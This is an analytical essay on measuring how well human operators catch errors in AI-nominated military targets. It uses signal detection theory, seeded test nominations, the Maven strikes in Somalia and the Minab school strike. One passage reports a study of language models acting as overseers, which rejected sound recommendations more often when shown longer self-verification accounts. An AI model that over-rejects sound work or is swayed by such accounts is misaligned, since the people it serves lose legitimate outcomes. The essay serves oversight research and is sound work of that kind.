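
A = pH + (1 − p)F

The correct approval rate, H, cannot exceed 1. Valid nominations can therefore make up at most a share p of the queue's approvals, and any approvals beyond that must be invalid:

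F ≥ (A − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 nominations are valid and an operator approves 970. At least 70 of the approvals must be invalid, so the operator approved at least 70% of the 100 invalid nominations. The analyst can calculate this without knowing which approvals were invalid. If the operator does no worse than chance, F is no higher than H and therefore no higher than A, which gives an upper limit. The table gives both limits for an approval rate of 97%.

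| Prior validity (p) | Lowest possible F | Highest F if the operator does no worse than chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 80% | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 95% | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 97% or more | 0 | 0.97 |

Once p reaches the approval rate, the bound gives no information, because the operator could have approved only valid nominations. Below that point, the bound depends heavily on p, which the unit must derive from the software's error rates and the base rate for the same queue and period. For example, an increase in p from 88% to 92% lowers the minimum possible F from 0.75 to 0.63. Overestimating p makes the bound too low, so a critic who accepts the developer's optimistic figure will not overstate the problem.

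The lower bound on F can be far below the true value. Operator B approves 91% of a queue in which 90% of nominations are valid, which gives a bound of 0.09, but the true F is 0.69. The equal-variance model narrows the range if the unit knows roughly how sensitive its operators are. With an approval rate of 97% and a p of 0.9, F is 0.74 for an operator with a d′ of 2 and 0.86 for one with a d′ of 1. The criterion is about −1.6 in both cases.

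Outsiders cannot currently use even this method, because neither the US nor the Israeli military appears to have published an approval rate for machine nominations.

### Seeded nominations in a live queue

Airports measure security screeners at work with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags. A targeting unit could similarly seed the real nominations with ones it knows to be invalid and block their execution. The share of these seeds that an operator approves estimates F directly. The seeds should be as convincing as the software's real mistakes, unlike the catch items in a simulated test.

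An operator who approves none of 30 seeds has an F below about 10%, with 95% confidence, because an operator with an F of 10% would have only a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of approving none. The number of seeds needed for other limits is roughly 3 divided by the limit, so a unit needs 60 seeds with no approvals to show that F is below 5%, and 300 to show that it is below 1%. If the operator approved three of the 30, the 95% interval would run from 2% to 27%. At 60 requests an hour, with one nomination in 100 seeded, an eight-hour shift contains about five seeds, so 30 seeds take about six shifts.

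Seeds do not measure H, but the analyst can calculate it by rearranging the formula for the approval rate:

H = [A − (1 − p)F] / p

For Operator B, an F of 0.69 from the seeds and an approval rate of 0.91 on the ordinary nominations give an H of 0.93. The analyst can then calculate d′ and c without knowing whether any particular real target was valid. These estimates are rough. If Operator B approved 21 of 30 seeds, the 95% interval for F would run from 0.51 to 0.85, and d′ could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.7.

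The estimate also assumes that operators cannot recognise seeds. They might recognise one by its unusually clean imagery, its lack of earlier sightings or a location they remember. If operators recognise and reject half the seeds, the observed rate will be half the true F, and no approvals among 30 seeds will mean only that F is below about 19%. A unit can test this by giving other operators an even mix of seeds and genuine errors and asking them to identify the seeds. If they do much better than 50%, the seeds are too easy to recognise.

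Blocking strikes on approved seeds is the hardest part to get right. If a unit handles 5,000 nominations a day, 1% of them seeded, and operators approve 30% of the seeds, they approve about 5,500 seeds a year. A block that failed once in 100,000 times would leave about a 5% chance each year that someone would attack a target the unit had invented. A second block would greatly reduce the risk if the two failed independently, but one faulty software update could disable both.

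The safer design blocks every approval until a separate system confirms that the nomination is not a seed. A system that only checks approvals against a list of seeds would let an approved seed through if the list failed to load. But with the safer design, real strikes also stop when the confirming system fails, which some commanders would not accept. The unit must also keep approved seeds off other units' maps and strike lists, and out of the software's training data.

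A seed should refer to empty ground and to no living person, so that a strike would be less likely to kill anyone if every block failed. But an operator who checked the nomination against live video would then see that nothing was there, so seeding suits reviews of still images better than reviews of live video. A unit should not use seeds if its operators can release a weapon directly, with no later step at which to stop it.

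Seeds, the invalid nominations planted as tests, can change the behaviour they measure. If only 2% of nominations are invalid, adding one seed per 100 nominations raises the invalid share to about 3%, and people catch more errors when errors are more common. Operators who expect punishment for approving seeds may reject anything odd, including real launchers. Others may approve an odd nomination, assuming it is a test that the system will block. The unit can check for these effects by comparing approval rates on ordinary nominations before and after it introduces seeds.

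Feedback could make operators look for the features of recent seeds, as the extra trials did in Becker and colleagues' experiment. A unit that wants to measure normal performance should therefore delay telling operators how they did. But an operator who has approved a seed may then believe for days that a strike followed. Telling operators in advance that the queue will contain seeds, without saying when they will appear, would be more honest than seeding in secret and would probably damage trust less.

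### Repeat review without an answer key

A unit can also have several people review the same real nominations independently. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from such data when nobody knows the correct answers, using doctors' assessments of patients as an example. Their method, a latent class model, treats the truth about each case as a hidden category and finds the error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement. Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two diagnostic tests are enough to estimate error rates if researchers apply both to two populations where the disease is not equally common.

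Such a model can work only if the records supply at least as many independent facts as there are unknowns. Each reviewer has an unknown H and F, and each queue has an unknown p. Two reviewers can produce four patterns of answers, but the shares of these patterns add up to 1, so they supply only three independent facts. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns, which supply seven.

| Design | Unknowns | Independent facts |
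|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, one queue | 5 | 3 |
| Three reviewers, one queue | 7 | 7 |
| Two reviewers, two queues with different p | 6 | 6 |

The first design cannot work without outside information, and the other two supply just enough. The analyst must also assume that reviewers do better than chance, because the data would look the same if the labels "valid" and "invalid" were swapped. In the design with two queues, each reviewer's H and F must be the same in both. A unit cannot create the second queue by changing the software's cut-off, because that would also change how convincing the invalid nominations are.

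The assumption most likely to fail is that reviewers make mistakes independently of one another, given whether the nomination is valid. All the reviewers see nominations that the same software selected, usually with the same imagery and confidence score. A crane lorry that looks like a launcher from the drone's angle will fool the second and third reviewers for the same reason it fooled the first.

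An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Three reviewers each approve 90% of valid nominations, and 10% of the queue is invalid. On the display, 60% of the invalid nominations look exactly like valid targets, so each reviewer approves 90% of those too. The other 40% look wrong, and each reviewer approves only 5% of them. The true F is therefore 0.56, and d′ is 1.1.

A latent class model would classify the convincing errors as valid, because nothing in the reviewers' answers distinguishes them from valid nominations. It would estimate a p of 96%, an F of 0.05 and a d′ of 2.9. It would also fit the data perfectly, so the usual checks would not reveal the problem, and adding a fourth or fifth reviewer with the same display would not help. The model would measure only how well reviewers detect errors that are visible on the screen.

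Some versions of the model allow for dependence between reviewers, but each added term is another unknown, and the designs in the table provide no extra facts from which to estimate it. It would help more to give one reviewer different evidence, such as a later satellite pass or a ground report, and to hide the software's score and the earlier decisions from that person. The unit should also compare the model's estimate of p with one from another source. In the example, an independent estimate of 90% would show that the model had misclassified more than half of the invalid nominations.

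### Comparing operators who receive cases at random

If nominations are assigned to operators at random, all the operators face the same prior validity, and differences in their records reflect differences between the operators. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) used this approach to study how radiologists in the US veterans' health system diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays. Patients reached radiologists roughly at random, yet some diagnosed pneumonia much more often than others. If the radiologists had differed only in how readily they made the diagnosis, those who made it more often would have missed fewer cases. Instead, they tended to miss more, so the radiologists must also have differed in skill. Chan and his co-authors attributed 39% of the variation in diagnoses to skill.

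The same logic works for target approval, with the errors reversed. Researchers could find the radiologists' missed cases because patients came back ill, whereas a targeting unit is more likely to learn about wrongful approvals. The share of all nominations an operator received that were wrongly approved is W = (1 − p)F. If operators differ only in leniency, W must rise with the approval rate. In the first worked example, Operator A approves 77% of nominations with a W of 1.6%, while the operator with a d′ of 1 and a c of 0 approves only 65% with a W of 3.1%, so the two must differ in more than leniency.

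The method can also estimate p, the invalid share of the queue. An operator who approved everything would have an approval rate, A, of 100%, and W would equal p. An analyst can plot W against A for the real operators and extend the line to A = 100%. The table shows invented operators who all have a d′ of 2 and share a queue in which 10% of nominations are invalid.

| Criterion (c) | Share approved (A) | Wrongful approvals as a share of all nominations (W) |
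|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 1.6% |
| −1 | 93% | 5.0% |
| −1.5 | 96% | 6.9% |
| −2 | 98% | 8.4% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 10% |

A straight line through the points for the two most lenient operators reaches 9.7% at full approval, close to the true 10%. A line through the points for the two strictest reaches only 6.5%, because the curve bends upwards. An analyst who relied on that second line would estimate the strictest operator's F at 0.24 instead of 0.16. The extrapolation is reliable only if somebody in the unit already approves nearly everything. It also fails if the most lenient operators are less skilled than the rest, because the points then lie on different curves.

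Investigators do not have to find every wrongful approval, provided they miss the same share of each operator's. If they find half, every W in the table halves, including the value at full approval. F is the ratio of each W to that value, so it stays the same, although the estimate of p will be too high. However, a strict operator's wrongful approvals are mostly the most convincing errors, which investigators are also likely to miss, so strict operators may look better than they are.

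Assignment may already be random in units where the next free operator takes the next nomination. It is not random if experienced staff take the difficult cases or if night shifts receive different targets. The analyst can check whether operators within each shift received nominations with similar target types and confidence scores.

### Official assessments and independent investigations

Comparing operators still requires someone to judge the approved targets after the strike. The military has the video, the intelligence and the record of who approved what, but it has a stake in the judgment and may never visit the site. Independent investigators can interview survivors, but they seldom know what the operator saw, and armed groups may influence what survivors say.

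Official and independent counts of civilian deaths from US strikes in Somalia differ widely. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, put the number killed since 2007 at 71 to 139, while US Africa Command (AFRICOM) acknowledged two. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?") cites more recent totals from the Guardian, with Airwars counting up to 170 deaths in 103 suspected incidents, against six that AFRICOM confirms. An auditor who used the official count as ground truth would find almost no wrongful approvals, however many the operators had made.

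According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), AFRICOM explained part of the gap by saying that the armed group al-Shabaab had used old or doctored footage and coerced some civilians into making false claims. Allegations therefore need careful examination, but AFRICOM's denials have not always been correct either. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* records a strike in which AFRICOM admitted civilian deaths in April 2019 after a year of denials. Auditors would have scored that strike differently before and after the admission.

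Official reviews can also confirm very large tolls. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Defense Department report, which Congress required, acknowledging that U.S. strikes caused those deaths in Yemen in 2025.

The standard of proof that reviewers apply matters as much as their access. AFRICOM confirmed that it carried out strikes near the town of Jamaame on 14 and 15 November 2025, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. It concluded that the evidence linking the strikes to the reported deaths of 10 to 12 civilians did not meet the preponderance standard, under which a link must be more likely than not. AFRICOM did not say whether it had interviewed witnesses. The Guardian's investigation, summarised by Al Jazeera, used witness accounts, video and X-rays of injured children, and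 found that 12 civilians had died, eight of them children. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency also counted 12 deaths, but over the following three days and from ground fighting as well as airstrikes, so its count does not establish who was responsible.

An assessment of this kind is itself a yes/no decision with a criterion. Before an attack, Article 50 of Additional Protocol I resolves doubt in favour of civilian status, but in an assessment like the one at Jamaame, doubt leads to a finding that the military did not establish harm. An auditor should therefore record such a case as unknown and calculate F twice, once counting all unknown cases as valid and once counting them all as invalid.

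The range of possible rates will often be wide. The Nation reported that Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes in Lower Shabelle, the one region it could investigate. AFRICOM had carried out more than 100 strikes in two years. If exactly 100 strikes took place and each of the five killed at least one civilian, between 5% and 100% of all the strikes killed civilians. It would be wrong to estimate total civilian deaths by multiplying 14 by 20, because Amnesty did not choose the five strikes at random.

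Civilian deaths also do not correspond exactly to wrongful approvals. A strike on a real commander may kill a family next door, and a strike on an empty barn that the software mistook for a depot may kill nobody. A count of civilian deaths would also leave out invalid targets who are not civilians. A photograph caption in Shabibi's analysis for Airwars describes a US strike in Somalia in September 2016 that killed up to 22 members of friendly forces.

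Even a perfect list of invalid strikes would not be enough to calculate F. Suppose 10% of the targets struck were invalid. An operator who approved every nomination in a queue with a p of 0.9 would produce that result with an F of 1. An operator who approved 90% of valid and 10% of invalid nominations in a queue with a p of 0.5 would produce the same result with an F of 0.1.

### Maven in Somalia

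The fullest attempt to connect military AI with recorded harm is *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis that Airwars and the Intercept published together in November 2026. It compares US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Maven's image-recognition software reached a base there. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the counts, which cover two years on each side of that date.

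| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose 2.4-fold. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. Roughly nine of the 64 strikes in the first period harmed civilians, compared with at least 31 of the 153 in the second. If strikes are treated as independent, the share that harmed civilians could be anywhere from 4 percentage points lower to 17 points higher in the second period than in the first. It is therefore unclear from these counts whether the average strike became more dangerous to civilians.

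The rules also changed shortly before the software arrived. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which lifted a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until that June, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for who could be targeted "changed dramatically" and that this led to strikes that would not have happened before. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that lower-ranking commanders could now authorise strikes. Shabibi acknowledges both changes and the wider use of private contractors.

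A looser standard of proof could have produced the whole pattern without any change in the software or the operators' ability to tell valid targets from invalid ones. In a hypothetical queue where half the nominations are valid and operators have a d′ of 2, lowering the criterion from 1 to 0 raises approvals from 261 to 500 per thousand nominations and the invalid share of those approvals from 4% to 16%.

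Strikes had also begun to increase before Maven could have had much effect. The software arrived in December 2017, and AFRICOM counted 35 strikes that year and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. These official figures are lower than Airwars' because Airwars includes alleged strikes that the US has not declared.

Outsiders also do not know which strikes used the software, because the military classifies that information. According to the analysis, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Manson's book reports that the early models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10%. The sources do not give these figures for Somalia, where the military collected the drone footage it first used to train the software. "Detection accuracy" may also mean the share of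 objects that the software found rather than the share of its nominations that were correct, so an analyst cannot use it as p.

Palantir told Airwars and the Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. The published analysis includes no response from the Pentagon. Shabibi's statement that there is no evidence AI reduced harm is fair, since those who claim it did bear the burden of proof. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the rule change, so it could not have detected a reduction either. It also doesn't report how many nominations operators rejected.

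Shabibi also describes one case in which the software did find the target. During the 2019 raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the commander approved an invalid nomination, but an auditor who accepted the military's decision would not count the approval as an error.

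Newer records are unlikely to allow a cleaner comparison. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that in 2025 AFRICOM stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments with its strike announcements. Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. That leaves hardly any strikes without Maven for comparison.

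### The school in Minab

Much more is public about one error in the war with Iran. On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives an early count from UN and Iranian officials of at least 168 deaths.

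The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a Bloomberg investigation citing more than two dozen current and former officials. It reports that US analysts noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

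Pentagon investigators concluded that faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy dependence on AI contributed to the strike, according to the same officials. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence. Officials also pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

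These accounts come from anonymous officials, and the military has not published the inquiry. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, although the Pentagon said it was continuing. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed a related intelligence review. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, but that finding does not address how well any operator judged the evidence.

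The Minab school was plainly an invalid target, so the strike has the reliable label that most combat records lack. But it may not be a case of someone wrongly approving a machine's nomination. The site was on the target list because of its old classification, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, has said humans kept final authority over what to attack.

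Reports also conflict on what an approver could have seen. According to NDTV, the New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. But an even older commercial image, from 2018, showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. If the approver's image was too poor to show these features, studying it more carefully would not have revealed the error. If it did show them, the approver may have overlooked them, never opened the image or trusted the database over the picture. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the information was unavailable in the first case and unnoticed or misinterpreted in the second.

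An auditor cannot estimate an error rate from one error. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day, and the Minab strike was investigated because of how many children died there. If ten of the day's nominations had been invalid, even a strict operator with a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.05 would have had a 40% chance of approving at least one. To use the strike as evidence for or against the people who approved it, an auditor would need to know what their display showed, how long they spent on the review and what they decided about the other nominations that day.

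## Choosing a remedy for the fault that was measured

A unit that knows why its wrongful approvals have risen can choose a remedy that addresses the cause. In the invented specimen test, operators approved 21% of invalid nominations at 20 requests an hour and 51% at 180. The increase had three causes. In decisions that operators made with care, d′ fell from 2.2 to 1.8 and c fell from −0.3 to −0.6, and operators approved a fifth of all nominations without reading them. The table shows what each repair would achieve on its own at 180 requests an hour.

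| Repair | H | F |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Sensitivity restored to 2.2 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Criterion restored to −0.3 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Unread nominations reviewed as carefully as the rest | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Unread nominations rejected | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| All three faults repaired | 0.92 | 0.21 |

Ordering operators to be stricter would not affect the nominations they approve without opening, and while those approvals continue, F cannot fall below 0.2. Rejecting the unopened nominations reduces F more than any other single repair, but it also rejects a fifth of the valid targets.

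### More time and better evidence

The most direct remedy for lost sensitivity is more time. In the luggage-screening experiment by Rieger and colleagues, people given ten seconds per image discriminated much better than people given five. Capping the request rate gives reviewers more time and need not reduce output. On the invented curve used earlier, a cut from 180 requests an hour to 104 raised valid approvals at the best criterion from 42 an hour to 50, though a cut to 20 reduced them to 13. A unit could reasonably set its cap between the rate that yields the most valid approvals and the rate below which d′ stops rising.

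A cap on the daily average would fail, because an hour's nominations could still arrive in ten minutes. Software that releases each nomination only after the operator has finished the previous one prevents this. It also creates a backlog, so the unit has to decide in advance that nominations left in it stay unapproved.

Once extra time stops helping, the operator needs information that the software did not use, such as a ground report or a list of protected sites. Raw imagery is useful if it contains details that the software's summary leaves out, but it takes time to inspect. Exploring the evidence also did not significantly raise d′ in Benk and Miller's experiment.

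Talbert recommends rival explanations, but no published experiment appears to have measured whether they raise d′ in target approval. If the same software writes the rival explanations from the same data, they will probably omit whatever the software missed the first time.

### Explanations and displays

Explanations can move the criterion in either direction. They made Benk and Miller's participants more willing to say yes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite, but it tested five language models as overseers rather than people. The models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all of a user's requirements or broke one, and when it broke one, the display always included a customer review that revealed the fault. The researchers varied the accompanying account of how an assistant had supposedly checked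 its work, and whether each review was labelled with the name of the restaurant it described.

The models rejected more than 99% of the faulty recommendations whether the account was long, short or absent, but they also rejected more of the sound ones as it grew longer. Chen and colleagues treat rejection as "yes". With approval as "yes" instead, H for the most susceptible model fell from 0.42 to 0.04, while F for all five together stayed below 0.01. Two of the models barely changed.

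These results are not evidence about human operators. Detection was so close to perfect that the experiment could hardly have revealed a gain in sensitivity, and the faults to be detected were always visible, unlike many of the errors that matter in targeting. The finding that labels on the reviews reduced wrongful rejections would be easy to test on people. A targeting display could likewise label every image and report with its object, source and date, which might have exposed the outdated entry for the school in Minab.

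*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses. The workshops did not measure d′ or c, and the preferred approach would be risky in a targeting queue because it leaves the software's most confident mistakes unchecked.

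### Moving the criterion

Commanders can calculate in advance how many fewer valid targets operators would approve under a stricter criterion. At 60 requests an hour, the operators in the specimen test had a d′ of 2.2 and a c of −0.6. If commanders set the payoff ratio, R, at 20, the best c would be 0.36. Each operator would then approve about 42 valid targets an hour instead of 52, and 0.4 invalid ones instead of 1.9.

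Telling operators the payoffs is easy but probably not enough. In the dot experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who saw the reward cue first made less than a third of the ideal adjustment for rewards. Feedback that weights each error by R may help more, but it requires knowing which decisions were errors. That is seldom possible in combat, so a unit would have to use archived or seeded nominations.

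Another option is to have the system, rather than the operator, apply the cut-off. The operator rates how likely the nomination is to be valid, and the system approves it only if the rating is above a set level, such as 95% for an R of 20. Commanders could then change the cut-off without retraining anyone. The scheme depends on well-calibrated ratings, and it would fail if operators learned to enter a rating above the cut-off whenever they wanted a strike to go ahead.

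If the procedure makes approval the easier answer, the unit can require a reason for approvals as well as rejections. Nobody appears to have tested whether equal effort changes the criterion. A reason that takes ten seconds to give uses a sixth of the available time at 60 requests an hour and half of it at 180, and operators tend to paste stock phrases. Asking them to select the displayed item that counts most strongly against the target would take less time, and they would find it harder to answer without looking.

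A unit can also treat non-response as rejection, so that a nomination lapses if nobody answers it in time. This prevents approval through inaction, but it also rejects valid targets, and more of them as the load rises. In the earlier invented example, H fell to 0.42 with half of the queue unread. Operators might respond by clicking "approve" just before the deadline, so the unit should check whether approvals bunch in the final seconds.

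None of these remedies helps an operator who lacks the authority to reject a nomination. Faas and colleagues describe a theory by Sterz and others that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions and the right motivation.

### Stopping unread approvals

A minimum viewing time would prevent three-second approvals, but on its own it takes time away from other nominations. Suppose an operator at 180 requests an hour spends three seconds on each of the 36 that they approve unread. That leaves about 24 seconds for each of the other 144. If the operator had to read all 180, the average would fall to 20 seconds. Keeping it at 24 would take about 21% more operators or a correspondingly lower request rate. The operator may also look at something else until the approval button unlocks.

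Random audits of the display logs take little work because no one has to establish which targets were valid. If an operator made a fifth of their approvals without opening the image, a supervisor who checks the logs for 20 randomly chosen approvals has a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. But the logs record only whether an operator opened an image. Operators who know about the audit may open images without studying them, which catch items can reveal.

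Adding operators would address the lack of time that causes both unread approvals and hurried reviews. Cutting each operator's load from 180 requests an hour to 60 takes three times as many operators. This remedy is most likely to fail if commanders see spare capacity and ask the software for more nominations. If staff and volume both triple, review time does not change, so a unit that adds operators should also cap total requests per hour.

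### Adding a second reviewer

Requiring two approvals is a familiar safeguard, and we can calculate its effect with signal detection theory. Operator B, with a d′ of 1 and a c of −1, has an H of 0.933 and an F of 0.691. If two such operators review every nomination independently and both must approve, H falls to 0.933², or 0.87, and F falls to 0.691², or 0.48. The table shows the results of this and some alternatives for the invented queue of 900 valid and 100 invalid nominations.

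| Arrangement | H | F | Valid approved | Invalid approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, c = −1 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 840 | 69 |
| One stricter reviewer, c = −0.63 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 784 | 55 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.87 | 0.48 | 784 | 48 |
| Two reviewers, half of first approvals endorsed unread | 0.90 | 0.58 | 812 | 58 |
| Two reviewers, 80% of first approvals endorsed unread | 0.92 | 0.65 | 829 | 65 |

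The second reviewer prevents 21 wrongful approvals but also blocks 56 valid targets. A single, stricter reviewer would prevent 14 wrongful approvals while blocking the same number of valid targets, with no extra labour. Two-thirds of the benefit therefore comes from requiring more evidence, and one-third from having another person look.

Two people can do better than the "both must approve" rule allows, because the rule discards the difference between a confident approval and a hesitant one. If both rated their confidence and the unit averaged the ratings, their combined d′ could reach √2, or 1.41, and F would be 0.39 at the same H.

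The last two rows cover the case where the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and endorses some approvals without reading them. If the second reviewer endorses 80% of approvals this way, the second review prevents only four errors instead of 21. Hiding the verdict is not enough if the system forwards only approvals, because the second reviewer can then infer it. The unit should mix in a random sample of rejected nominations, which would also help auditors estimate how many rejections were wrong.

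Independence can fail even when neither reviewer knows the other's answer. In the earlier example of three reviewers who share a display, 60% of invalid nominations look exactly like valid targets. Adding a second reviewer there lowers F only from 0.56 to 0.49 and lowers H from 0.90 to 0.81. In the same queue, the unit would stop seven wrongful approvals but lose 81 valid targets. A second reviewer should therefore have different evidence if possible.

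When staff numbers are fixed, adding a second review also halves the time available for each review. On the invented speed–accuracy curve, two people with 20 seconds each could reach a combined d′ of at most 1.87, even if their errors were independent and their ratings were averaged, while one person with 40 seconds would reach 2.07. Two people do better than one person with twice the time only when each has more than about 25 seconds. An overloaded unit should therefore lengthen the first review before adding a second.

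### What official texts require

None of the main official texts on autonomy in weapons appears to set a maximum request rate, a minimum review time or a maximum error rate. The US Department of Defense's policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023, replacing a 2012 version), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgement for every situation. A statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes further than the directive, claiming that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop".

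The directive is also due for an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to make it and required a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by late November. CSIS argues that the directive would need a new definition to treat a software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. Until the definition changes, the directive may not apply to software that only nominates targets.

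The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, addresses the problem more directly but is not legally binding. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. Lauren Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, cites the declaration as a sign that governments increasingly recognise automation bias as a central problem. The declaration includes no way to measure whether the training has worked.

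A UN expert group has discussed similar wording for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans certain arms. The group's working draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, called for measures to "prevent and mitigate" automation bias as far as possible, as well as realistic simulations in testing, operator training, and "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, described automation bias as a threat to meaningful human control.

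States adopted the group's final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that it is not binding and that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that late changes removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Its list of deletions does not mention automation bias, but the December wording may still not have survived.

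According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye says the references to control and judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control. If other states agree, the report adds little that an auditor could enforce.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to develop an instrument over two years, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegations chose the word "develop" because some objected to "negotiate". Even a binding instrument might not cover target approval. Human Rights Watch describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention, but the operator in a targeting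 queue does intervene, at least formally.

A measurable rule could require each operator to reject 60 out of 60 realistic seeded nominations at the highest request rate the unit uses, which would show with 95% confidence that F was below 5%. The unit would also have to report H, because an operator could pass by rejecting everything.

### Whether late approval is the right safeguard

Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that approval at the moment of attack is the least reliable place to correct a machine's mistake. He imagines soldiers who have intelligence linking a threat to a white van and then see one. They have to judge it from its movements, its timing and how far it departs from local habits. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model; otherwise,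 the decision depends on the intuition of someone who is tired and under stress.

Santoro answers the usual objection, that combat is too varied for any model, by arguing that a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data is unlikely to be easier for one hurried person. He wants commanders and designers to decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against civilian harm, and operators to watch for signs that the whole system is failing. He objects to approval by someone who has very little time and "no more information than the system itself possesses".

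Much of this agrees with the analysis of payoffs. An operator with 20 seconds should not have to choose R, and an operator who sees only what the software saw adds little. Kahn also warns that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. Her example is F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. But a catapult launch is a repeated physical process with an obvious correct outcome, so engineers can test the automation thoroughly. Nobody has comparable evidence that targeting software works among civilians in a new place.

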